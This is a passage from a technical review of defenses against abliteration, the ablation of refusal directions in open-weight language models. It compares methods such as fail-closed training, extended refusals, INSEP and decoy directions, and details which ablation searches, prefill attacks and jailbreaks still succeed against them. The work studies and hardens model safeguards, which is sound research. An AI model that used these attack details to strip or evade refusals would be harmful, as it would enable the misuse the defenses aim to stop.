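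These similarities give a rough estimate of the edit's norm. Coalson and Hong measured only the part of each direction at right angles to the earlier ones, so the contributions of the first five combine by Pythagoras's theorem to about √5 × 0.075, or 0.17. Removing all ten directions therefore changes a typical activation by around 17% of its length, compared with 10% for removing the original model's single direction. The larger edit still fails to restore harmful behavior in the fail-closed model, although the smaller one is enough in the original. These figures are averages over layers and prompts, but they suggest that the training did more than slightly lengthen the edit that worked before.

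Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds pushed refusal into a nonlinear form that a search for directions does not capture. If so, the edit rank may not have risen. Suppose harmful prompts have the activations (10, 10) and (−10, −10), harmless ones have (10, −10) and (−10, 10), and the model refuses when the product of the two coordinates is above 50. Both kinds of prompt have an average activation of zero, so their difference in means gives no direction to ablate. But a rank-one edit that sets the first coordinate to zero also makes the product zero, and the model complies. The nonlinear form only makes this edit harder to find, and a gradient search might still find it fairly easily.

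The last five directions could also be backups that stay inactive until an edit removes the first five. Ordinary models contain dormant refusal features like this. Removing the first five directions and measuring whether the last five become active would test for such backups.

A third possibility is that the search had stopped finding important directions. It looks for a direction whose removal makes the current model comply, but such a direction may not exist in a model with working backups. The search may then return one that induces refusal when added but plays no part in ordinary refusals. The check for new directions would not prevent this, because it only requires that a candidate of length one keep a remainder longer than 0.00001 after the part inside the earlier span is subtracted. A direction less than a thousandth of a degree outside the span could pass. Wollschläger and colleagues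 use a far stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the others unchanged in later layers. The ten rounds may therefore have produced fewer than ten distinct refusal mechanisms.

### New directions on the finished model

An attacker who downloads the finished model would not have the ten training directions but could attack it without them. Brugere and colleagues raise this objection to earlier defenses that train against an estimated direction, because an attacker can estimate a new one with different prompts, at another layer or from another token position. The relevant test is therefore to search for directions in the finished model.

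Coalson and Hong ablated one new direction at a time in the fail-closed Llama-3-8B model. Ablating a new difference-in-means direction restored compliance on 0.0% of harmful requests, while a direction from a new gradient search restored it on 17.0%.

The 0.0% result rules out the simple case of eleven copied signals, because the difference in means would then have given the direction that removes them all. The 17.0% result means that a single direction is still enough for about one request in six. For a target success rate above 17.0%, the edit rank appears from this search to be more than one. By contrast, in the original model, ablating one difference-in-means direction disabled most refusals.

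An evaluator who used only the difference in means would have called the defense perfect. The gap between 0.0% and 17.0% is about what one would expect if some refusals had moved into a form that can be detected with gradients but not with averages.

Removing one new direction does more damage than removing all ten training directions (17% against 1%). The new direction presumably lies partly outside their span, since otherwise removing the whole span would have removed it too. Training against ten directions still left the model vulnerable to the removal of an eleventh, and testing only those ten could not have revealed this.

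DeepRefusal, which trains against one direction, did at least as well on Llama-3-8B in Xie and colleagues' own tests with single directions. The two groups used different prompts and searches, so we can't rank the methods from these results. But the results provide no evidence that ten rounds of removal protect against a single new direction better than one round does.

The extra rounds should help most against edits that remove several directions at once, but Coalson and Hong did not test removing two or more new directions together. Removing several could change the results considerably, since each added direction raised the attack success rate in Wollschläger and colleagues' tests on an undefended model. Brugere and colleagues cite an attack that defeats the circuit-breaker defense by removing a set of directions, although the defense withstands the removal of a single standard one. Plotting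 the success rate against the number of new directions removed, before and after training, would measure the edit rank much more directly than existing tests do.

The original model's curve also matters because its edit rank isn't always one. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating one direction disabled refusal in small Qwen3 models but not in models with 8 billion parameters or more. Success kept rising as the number of ablated directions went from one to three to five. A better search might find a single direction that works in the large models too. Still, a defended model that needs three directions would be less impressive if the original also needed three.

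Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering. Coalson and Hong tested only models without this ability, and they warn that the method may not carry over directly to reasoning models because training for reasoning may produce nonlinear refusal mechanisms.

### Switching off neurons

Another experiment uses an edit that does not involve refusal directions. Earlier work had found that setting a small share of a model's neurons to zero can eliminate most refusals. Coalson and Hong looked for neurons that matter on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones, set varying numbers of them to zero, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on general tests.

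Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% with less than an 8% loss of accuracy. After fail-closed training, models lost about 19% in accuracy before the attack success rate first exceeded 85%. Llama-3-8B was harder to edit in this way even before training. The original reached an 88% attack success rate after a 13% loss of accuracy, and the trained version reached only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

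This is some of the better evidence for the method, because training did not simulate this edit and the comparison includes how much the edit damages the model. It supports the idea that an attacker would have to accept a less capable model. However, the measure of success was crude. It was based on the opening words of each answer, so a damaged model that produced nonsense could count as having complied. This problem probably affects the trained models more, since they had lost more of their abilities, so the true gap may be wider.

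### Jailbreak prompts and harmless requests

Coalson and Hong designed the method mainly to stop jailbreak prompts. Across six kinds of jailbreak and five models, the average success rate was 28% with no defense, 3.3% after DeepRefusal, 2.08% after LAT and 1.64% after fail-closed training. The difference between LAT and fail-closed training is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051 after adjustment for multiple comparisons).

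The averages don't show how much the two versions of Gemma 2 9B differ on individual attacks. An attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 17.5% of requests to the LAT version but only 3.0% of requests to the fail-closed version. Writing the request with its words in reverse order never succeeded on the LAT version but succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the fail-closed version, and that result accounts for almost half of the fail-closed average.

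Part of the protection seems to come from redundancy. In the original Llama-3-8B, jailbreaks lowered the activity of the refusal direction by 43% to 71%. In the fail-closed model, they lowered the activity of the five active directions by 10% to 58%, and the effect on each direction varied by attack. Two of the attacks cut the activity of the first two directions by more than half but that of the next three by about a third or less.

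But LAT reaches nearly the same success rate against jailbreak prompts, and in Abbas and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, it made refusal more concentrated. Resistance to jailbreak prompts is therefore a poor guide to the rank of the edit needed to restore harmful behavior.

The advantage over LAT and DeepRefusal is clearer in over-refusal. The table shows how many of 50 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts each model answered.

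| Model | No defense | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 60% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 76% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 74% | 62% | 76% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 94% | not tested | 38% | 100% |

The 200 harmful-sounding prompts in the fail-closed training data came from the same collection as these 50, which probably helped the model answer them. Even so, the fail-closed Llama-3-8B model probably does not withstand edits just by refusing by default, since it answers 92% of the prompts most likely to trigger a mistaken refusal. Its refusals must depend on some ability to recognize harmful requests, at least when the model is unedited.

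Other abilities changed little. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 62.1% to 61.6% across the four Llama and Gemma models. On Granite-4.1-8B, the score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 6.9 to 6.8, while DeepRefusal lowered it to 5.9.

The fail-closed Llama-3-8B model is vulnerable when an attacker writes the opening words of its answer. Under this attack, it complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of harmful requests. In Xie and colleagues' tests, DeepRefusal withstood the attack only when its training data included harmful openings, and fail-closed training includes none. The refusals in that training always start at the first token of the answer, so the model isn't trained to refuse after an answer has begun, even if many directions can trigger a refusal at the start.

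## Changing the wording of refusals to spread them over more directions

Fail-closed alignment and the earlier removal methods edit a model's activations or weights during training. Two other methods instead change only the refusals that the model learns to write. Both start from the observation that safety-trained models refuse in very similar words. Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, answers questions about spying on Wi-Fi users, organized shoplifting and breaking into a cryptocurrency wallet with nearly the same opening, "I cannot provide". If this uniform wording concentrates refusal along one direction, longer or more varied refusals might spread it over several, and an edit to restore harmful behavior would have to remove more directions.

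### Extended refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) replace the short refusal with an answer that gives a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical explanation. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, the model describes what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and adds that phishing is illegal and can lead to identity theft and financial loss.

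GPT-4o wrote answers of this kind for 4,289 harmful prompts from four public collections. Abu Shairah and colleagues added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and fine-tuned three models on the combined 10,000 examples.

To attack each finished model, they computed a new difference in means at every layer and at several token positions. They edited the weights to remove each direction in turn, and kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal the most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The test used 550 harmful questions, and a language model judged whether each answer was safe. Arrows in the table point from the value before ablation to the value after. Lower perplexity is better.

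| Model | Refusals | Coherent answers | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 100% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 100% → 92.7% | 100% → 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 100% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100% → 90.9% | 100% → 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 |
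| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 100% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100% → 96.7% | 100% → 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 |

Ablation lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but by at most 9.1 points after training on extended refusals. A second judge put the trained models' refusal rates after ablation between 89.3% and 94.6%, so the result does not depend much on the choice of judge.

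This is a harder test than removing the old direction, which in Xie and colleagues' experiments made Llama-2-7B seem much better protected than it was. But Abu Shairah and colleagues tried only difference-in-means directions, and a gradient search found a more effective direction against Coalson and Hong's fail-closed model.

The experiment also lacks a control model trained on the same harmful prompts with ordinary short refusals. Some of the gain may come from more refusal training, which also raised the two Qwen models' refusal rates to 100% before any edit. The extra training probably doesn't explain most of the gain, at least in Llama-2-7B, because in Xie and colleagues' tests, more training on ordinary refusals protected that model only modestly against removal of a fresh direction.

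The scoring may also favor the method. The judge checks for unsafe content, so it would count a response as a refusal if the ablated model wrote the harmless overview and then trailed off, neither refusing nor helping.

### Entangled refusal or a damaged model

Ablation harmed the abilities of two models more after retraining than before. It lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score by 4.6 points after training on extended refusals, compared with 0.7 points before. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 5.2 points instead of 1.3, and its perplexity nearly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal has become intertwined with the models' general abilities. If so, that would be valuable in a defense, because removing the refusals would also make the model worse.

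However, showing this would require an edit that removes the refusals, and these edits mostly didn't. The losses show that the ablated directions matter for general ability, but they don't show that refusal depends on those directions. After this training, a model responds to harmful prompts with an encyclopedic overview and to harmless ones with a direct answer, so the difference in means will partly reflect that contrast. Ablating it could disrupt explanatory writing in general and leave the refusal mechanism mostly intact.

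Comparing all the candidate directions gives some support to the entanglement explanation. Directions that reduced refusal more also tended to lower MMLU scores and raise perplexity. But an edit that disrupts the model badly enough would have all three effects even if refusal and general ability were not entangled.

Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit the explanation well. After ablation it still refused 90.9% of the requests, yet it lost only half a point on MMLU, less than the original model lost, and 98.7% of its answers were coherent. So neither damage nor entanglement is needed to explain its resistance. Damage can't explain most of the result in Llama-2-7B either. Even if the judge counted every incoherent answer as safe, about 82% of the answers would still be both coherent and safe. A better test of entanglement would be to find the least damaging edit that restores compliance on, for example,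 half of the requests, and measure how much ability the model loses with that edit.

### More directions or a worse estimate

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions. They inferred this from refusal rates and did not measure it. They report no stable rank or other count of directions, and they ablated only one direction at a time.

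The paper measures the activations in only one way, by the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless activation at the final layer. Ablation shortened this distance by 26% to 38% in the original models and by 10% to 18% in the retrained models.

This distance is the length of the difference in means, so it can't be used to tell how many directions carry refusal. If nothing else changes, ablating a direction whose cosine similarity to the difference is c leaves √(1 − c²) of the length. The reductions for Qwen2.5-1.5B correspond to a similarity of about 0.78 in the original model and 0.50 after retraining, so the ablated direction is less closely aligned with the final layer's difference than before. A model with a single refusal direction would give the same result if the attacker had estimated that direction badly.

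*Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes another defense for open-weight models, instead describes extended refusals as spreading refusal over many token positions, and Brugere and colleagues describe them similarly. Token positions are different from directions, and directional ablation normally acts at every position, so moving the refusal later in the answer would not by itself protect it.

Extended refusals could, however, hide the refusal from the attacker's estimate. The candidate directions appear to come from the last few tokens of the prompt, when the model is about to write an overview. The refusal may not be determined until several sentences later. If removing a direction estimated just before the explicit refusal restored compliance, extended refusals would have made the edit harder to find without raising its rank. Abu Shairah and colleagues do not report trying this test.

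### Why identical openings concentrate refusal

Labunets offers a more exact account of how wording could affect the number of directions, based on the first token of the refusal. Training on a refusal that begins with token r adds the loss −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model currently gives that token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = Wp − w_r

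Here w_r is the output vector of token r, which the model multiplies by the activation to score that token. Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Moving the activation against the gradient shifts it toward w_r and away from the output vectors of the tokens that are currently most probable.

If every refusal begins with "I", then w_r is the same vector in every example. Wp varies from prompt to prompt, but unless it varies a lot, the gradients are nearly parallel. Training then pushes the activations on all harmful prompts in roughly the same direction.

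To quantify how varied the openings are, Labunets uses a matrix E with a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that c_k of the N refusals begin with token k. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are at right angles and the squared singular values of E are simply the counts c_k. These counts add up to N. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest, is therefore

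sr(E) = N / (largest c_k) = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

If eighty refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If they are spread evenly over sixteen openings, each opening occurs five times and the stable rank is 80/5 = 16. If forty begin with "I" and the other forty each begin with a different token, there are 41 openings, but the stable rank is only 80/40 = 2. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset dominated by one phrase will therefore probably bring little benefit.

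### From first tokens to activations

The stable rank of E describes the training text. Labunets tested how much of it carries over to the activations, using 80 harmful prompts that OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct normally refuses with an answer starting with "I". Without changing the model, Labunets paired these prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings and computed the gradients. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings. At the last layer, it soon leveled off because the model's own predictions, which supply the term Wp, stayed the same. At layer 7, where refusal is easy to disrupt, the stable rank was about twice as high as at the last layer.

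Labunets also proves a bound on how much the stable rank can change between layers. If the gradients pass back through one invertible linear map, their stable rank changes by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's greatest stretch to its smallest. One approximate map that Labunets fitted to the gradients had a κ of about 15, which would allow the stable rank to change by a factor of more than 200. The bound is consistent with the observed doubling but does little to predict it.

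Training changes activations only by changing weights, so Labunets took one tiny training step for each example and recorded how the activations moved. At layer 7, steps toward refusals moved them along the model's existing refusal direction, while steps toward jailbroken answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The main axis of this movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this model. First tokens therefore seem to explain a good part of the refusal direction, but not all of it.

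The account also covers only supervised fine-tuning on written refusals, not preference training or reinforcement learning. Among OLMo's published training stages, a working refusal direction first appears after supervised fine-tuning, as the account would predict, but ablating it has a considerably larger effect after the later preference training and reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning with 1 to 16 openings

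In the most direct test, Labunets taught the same OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts that it had previously answered. Each fine-tuning run used a different number of openings for the refusals (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16), with each opening appearing about equally often. Forty refusals can't be split evenly among 16 openings, so the stable rank of the first tokens in that run is at most 13.3.

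| Openings | Refusals sharing the most common opening | Stable rank of first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 13.3 |

Ablation can remove more refusals from a model that refuses more often, so Labunets compared models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the prompts. Models trained with more refusal openings had activations with a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer of their refusals.

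Labunets also measured the effect of ablation throughout training for two of the models. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points (22 of 40 prompts) with 8 openings and by at most 37.5 points (15 prompts) with 16. The difference of seven prompts, apparently from a single run of each kind, could easily be partly due to chance. The steady trend over five models is better evidence than this comparison.

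In both of these models, the effect of ablation peaked when refusal first reached its maximum, then declined as training continued. The amount of training therefore matters as well as the wording. The runs took different numbers of steps to reach the 60% mark, which may explain some of the difference between them.

This test favored the attacker because Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to measure its effect. Otherwise, the test was far from a realistic attack. It used one small model, and the prompts were harmless, so ablation restored ordinary chemistry answers rather than harmful behavior. Labunets did not study removing several directions, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense on their own.

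### Deciding to refuse and choosing the words

A higher stable rank does not necessarily mean that an editor has to remove more directions, as the earlier example with topic coordinates showed. After training on varied openings, one direction could still control whether the model refuses, while the extra directions only affect whether the refusal starts with "I" or "Sorry".

Training on randomly chosen openings may well produce a model like this. Labunets sampled the openings independently of the prompts' content, so nothing about a new prompt indicates which one to use. The pattern that carries over to new prompts is a single decision to refuse, followed by a roughly even spread of probability over sixteen first tokens. To predict the training openings any better, the model has to memorize which one goes with each of the 40 prompts. Some of the extra directions in the fine-tuned activations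 could reflect this memorization, and those would give little protection on prompts outside the training set.

The findings of Joad and colleagues support the same view, since their 11 refusal directions affected the style of a refusal much more than whether the model refused. However, ablation became less effective as Labunets added openings, which would not happen if the extra directions affected only the choice of words. Estimating the direction on one set of chemistry prompts and ablating it on another would help distinguish the two explanations.

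Refusal openings that depend on the request might work better, because different harmful prompts could then rely on different directions. Extended refusals vary this way, since they begin by describing the topic. The variety in their first tokens could therefore partly explain why they resist ablation, and their length might matter less than it seems. Neither paper compares long refusals that share an opening with short refusals whose openings vary, which would separate the effects of length and variety.

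### Effects on harmless requests

Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, even though over 40% of their training examples are refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how the wording of refusals affects over-refusal. They fine-tuned four models that had no previous safety training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the refusals. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful prompts (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

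| Refusals in the training data | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal in the middle of the reason | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Stock refusal at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then the reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
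| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| The reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Moving the refusal away from the start of the response and varying its wording both reduced over-refusal, with almost no increase in harmful compliance. With DeepRefusal, by contrast, over-refusal rose as training removed the refusal direction more often. The comparison with extended refusals is only approximate, because they put a topic overview before the refusal and make up a much larger share of the training data.

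A fixed, friendly opening also produced more over-refusal than giving the reason alone, even though the opening contains no refusal. Repetition itself therefore seems to cause some of the over-refusal. Kim and Kim examined which words in a harmless prompt most influenced the start of the answer. In the model trained on reasons alone, these words were relevant to the request's meaning in 78 of 79 cases. In the model trained on stock refusals, they were relevant in only 7, and the model mostly reacted to isolated risky words such as "kill".

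The first tokens were also more predictable after training on stock refusals, as expected from Labunets's account. Kim and Kim did not report ablating refusal directions, so their experiments do not show whether the wording that most reduces over-refusal also makes refusal harder to remove.

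## Making the refusal direction harder to estimate

Some recent defenses interfere with the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. The attacker usually starts with the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If refusal no longer depends on that direction, ablating it has little effect, and the attacker has to look for a better one. This makes a working restoration edit harder to find, but it does not necessarily increase the edit's norm or rank, because a short edit along one direction may still work for anyone who finds that direction.

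### How INSEP measures separability

INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a model until its activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. At each layer, training takes the activations at the last prompt token, finds their components along the current difference in means, and computes the separability

d = (average harmful component − average harmless component)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

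If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If the gap shrinks to 1, d falls to 1/2 = 0.5. Spreading the activations out can lower d just as much, since a gap of 4 with variances of 16 gives 16/32 = 0.5. Scaling down all the activations does not change d, because the numerator and the denominator fall by the same factor.

At layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33, which lowered d from about 15 to below 0.01. Training recomputes the direction at every step, so the model cannot lower d for long by moving the same signal to a new direction.

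### Choosing the prompts and keeping the behavior

Some groups of prompts could still be easy to separate even when average separability is low. If prompts about weapons were one such group, an attacker could estimate the direction from them alone. Each training step therefore draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and keeps the 64 of each kind that are most separable.

The selection needs a fixed axis because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate any two small sets of prompts. Brugere and colleagues first whiten the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. They then choose the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average. Each prompt's position on this axis is a single number, and the most separable subsets are runs of neighboring numbers. Each class has 65 such runs of 64 prompts,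 so the search compares 65² = 4,225 pairs instead of about 10³⁷ possible subsets per class. The weight update then makes the selected harmful and harmless prompts less separable along the difference between their own means.

The easiest way to make the two classes overlap would be to stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Three other losses work against this:

L = λ₁ d/d₀ + λ₂ L_refuse + λ₃ L_comply + λ₄ L_opening

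Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the λs weight the loss terms. L_refuse trains the model to reproduce the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and L_comply does the same for its answers to harmless ones. Both leave out requests that the original model handled wrongly. L_opening trains the model to refuse even when its answer already begins with words such as "Sure, here is". Training updates only a small adapter, not the original weights.

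Training without L_comply produced over-refusal and incoherent text. Removing the separability term made harm under directional ablation about seven times as high in Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the protection depends on that term.

### Why the model can still refuse

Suppose harmful prompts set coordinate A to 10 or −10, equally often, and harmless prompts set it to 0. The model refuses if A is above 2 or below −2. Coordinate B reflects the topic and does not affect refusal. It averages 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, with a variance of 1 in each class.

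A averages zero in both classes, so the difference in means lies along B, where the separability is 0.5. Ablating B leaves every refusal in place. The model has become harder to edit only for someone who relies on averages, because ablating A, an edit of rank one, still restores compliance on every harmful prompt. An edit of norm 8 is enough for any single prompt, as it was in the earlier model, where every harmful prompt had a value of 10 on the same coordinate. Ablation still works, but adding one fixed vector no longer does, because it would push half of the prompts farther from zero.

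INSEP makes the classes overlap along one direction but lets them differ along others. Linear concept erasure goes further. One such method, LEACE, provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept in the activations, but applying it to refusal would erase the refusals too, as INLP would.

Brugere and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.2-1B by comparing the difference in means with a whitened direction, which gives more weight to small but consistent differences between harmful and harmless prompts. For each direction, they measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher component along the direction than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). They also removed each direction and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

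| Model | AUC, difference in means | Harm after removing it | AUC, whitened direction | Harm after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.997 | 0.54 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| INSEP | 0.488 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.04 |

The INSEP model still separates the two classes almost perfectly along the whitened direction, but removing that direction does not restore harmful behavior. In the undefended model, the same direction already separates the classes at the first layer, before any processing related to refusal, so it probably reflects the content of the prompts. The test rules out one obvious alternative to the difference in means, but it was not a search for whichever direction now controls refusal.

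Changing the prompts did not help the attacker much. With prompts that were not used in INSEP training, the AUC along the difference in means rose to 0.65, but removing that direction gave a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. Estimates of the direction from separate sets of 300 prompts still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, down from 0.99, so the difference in means remains fairly consistent even though refusal no longer depends on it.

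INSEP trains on activations at the last prompt token. The attack became more effective when the attacker could also estimate directions at the four tokens before it. The highest harm score across three kinds of edit was then 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all five positions lowered that score to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

### Decoy Direction Optimization

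INSEP weakens the signal that the attacker measures. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a stronger, misleading one. Their method, DDO, freezes the model except for a few MLP neurons that contribute little to its output, in the main version one neuron in each of several layers. Each of these neurons reads the component a of its input along the refusal direction and writes

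s β a² σ(βa) u

to the residual stream. The decoy direction u is at right angles to the refusal direction, s and β set the strength, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The output is close to zero when a is negative and grows roughly with a² when a is large and positive.

With s = β = 1, a harmful prompt with a = 6 produces a decoy signal of about 36, and a harmless prompt with a = 1 produces a signal of about 0.7. The difference in means is then 5 along the refusal direction and about 35 along the decoy direction, so its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only 0.14.

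That alone does not protect the model. Ablating this estimate from the harmful activation (6, 36) lowers its refusal component from 6 to about 0.9, so a model that refuses only when this component is above 2 would comply. The refusal signal and the decoy rise together, so ablating one diagonal direction removes most of both, as with the copied signals in the discussion of ReFAT. Consistent with this, random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%.

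Muhamed and colleagues therefore optimize the decoy directions. One loss simulates the attack by estimating a new difference in means, ablating it, and penalizing any change in the model's output. The other losses preserve refusals and ordinary answers, and make the first token of a refusal more likely than words like "Sure". The attack's success rate fell to 1.8% with all four losses, compared with 43.2% without the loss that simulates the attack.

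The method reduced the average attack success rate to 8% or less in six model families. In Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model fully answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. A further edit to reduce over-refusal raised that share to 99.2%. An automated search over 200 weight edits succeeded on 18.0% of harmful requests, down from 88.7%.

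One optimization run uses 256 prompts and takes about two minutes on one GPU. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that this is 30 to 450 times less compute than a run of the trained defenses they compared it with. That estimate leaves out tuning, which took 30 trials for each of the main models, or about an hour per model at two minutes a trial.

The attacker's success rate stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts of each kind rose from 32 to 1,024. More data did not help because the decoy biases the estimate instead of making it noisier. The attacker needs a different kind of search.

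The method deliberately keeps the original refusal mechanism. Someone who knew the original direction could presumably still disable refusal with a rank-one edit that removes only that direction. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the original model, which limits the method to models whose unprotected weights nobody has published.

### What several decoys guarantee

An attacker may remove several directions at once, starting with those along which harmful and harmless activations differ most. Against DDO with one decoy signal, this attack succeeded 4% of the time when it removed one direction, 29% when it removed eight and 79% when it removed 32, the last being about the same as without a defense. These results measure only how many directions this particular search had to remove. They don't show that the defense raised the edit rank, because a better search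 might need to remove only the original direction.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound for an attacker who removes k directions. Let σ_k be the strength of the kth strongest decoy signal, ρ the strength of everything else that separates the two kinds of prompt, and ρ_R the part of ρ that belongs to refusal. If σ_k is greater than ρ, then

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

The overlap is the highest cosine similarity between any direction in the removed subspace and any direction that controls refusal. The theorem assumes that the decoys are at right angles to the refusal directions.

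Using more decoys protects against the removal of more directions, but a fixed budget makes each decoy weaker. If the decoys' squared strengths can add up to at most B², the kth strongest decoy has strength at most B/√k. The table gives an example with B = 60, ρ = 10 and ρ_R = 4.

| Equal decoys, and directions removed | Strength of each decoy | Bound on the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.08 |
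| 4 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 10 | none |

The experiments only partly support this trade-off. Removing a single direction succeeded 10% of the time with one decoy signal and 27% with four, as the theory predicts, but only 14% with eight. Extra decoys lowered the success rate of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%, too small a change to mean much.

The bound also limits the overlap, not the rate of compliance. In the example with the activation (6, 36), the overlap was only 0.14, but ablation removed most of the refusal signal. Muhamed and colleagues treat the link between overlap and compliance as a modeling assumption.

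The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who estimates a new direction after each removal. Against a version with eight decoy signals, this attack reached a success rate of 65% by the fifth round, with each round taking about two minutes. Against the undefended model, it reached 73% in the first round. The edits damaged the defended model more. Its score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 7.67 to 6.17 by the fifth round, while the undefended model lost only 0.42 points in the first. The defense added a few minutes of computation to the attack in this test, so the loss of quality was probably the greater deterrent.

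### Aliases and bait

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes AMRA, which replaces the refusal signal with random vectors called aliases. It edits the matrices that write the signal to the residual stream, then corrects the matrices that read from the stream so that later layers behave roughly as before. AMRA raised a refusal score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8 in Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 in Gemma-2-9B, but Gemma's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 56% to 34%. An alias is still a fixed vector, so recomputing the difference in means may recover it, which could explain the small gain on Llama. Truong notes that AMRA does not strengthen refusal itself and is useless if an attacker has the original weights.

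*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a pair of adapters in neighboring layers. The first corrupts the activations from which an attacker would estimate the refusal direction, and the second repairs them before the rest of the model uses them. An automated search for weight edits lowered the average refusal rate across four models to 71.75% with the defense and 16.25% without it. The attacker estimated the direction only from differences in means.

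### Directions that do not come from averages

An attacker can find a direction to remove without using class means. A gradient search like Wollschläger and colleagues' looks for directions whose removal changes the model's answers, even if harmful and harmless activations have the same average along them. In the example with coordinates A and B, such a search could find A. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed model fully withstood an attack using a new difference in means, but it did not fully withstand one using a direction from a gradient search.

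Brugere and colleagues state that they did not test an attacker who re-optimizes the direction on the defended model, and that INSEP is "not an impossibility result against every attacker". Their attackers' prompts also came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training data. For four of the eight models in their benchmark, the most effective attack on INSEP removed a set of local directions instead of the difference in means. They suggest reducing separability along several axes together, but have not tried it.

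INSEP also gives almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning, which does not need a refusal direction. After 100 fine-tuning steps, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

A gradient search on the finished INSEP and DDO models would show how much of their protection depends on the attacker estimating the refusal direction from average activations. If the search found a single direction that restored compliance with an edit of ordinary norm, the defenses would have only made that direction harder to find. If an extensive search failed, that would be the first good evidence that they had also increased the norm or rank of the edit needed.

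## How the methods compare under the same edits

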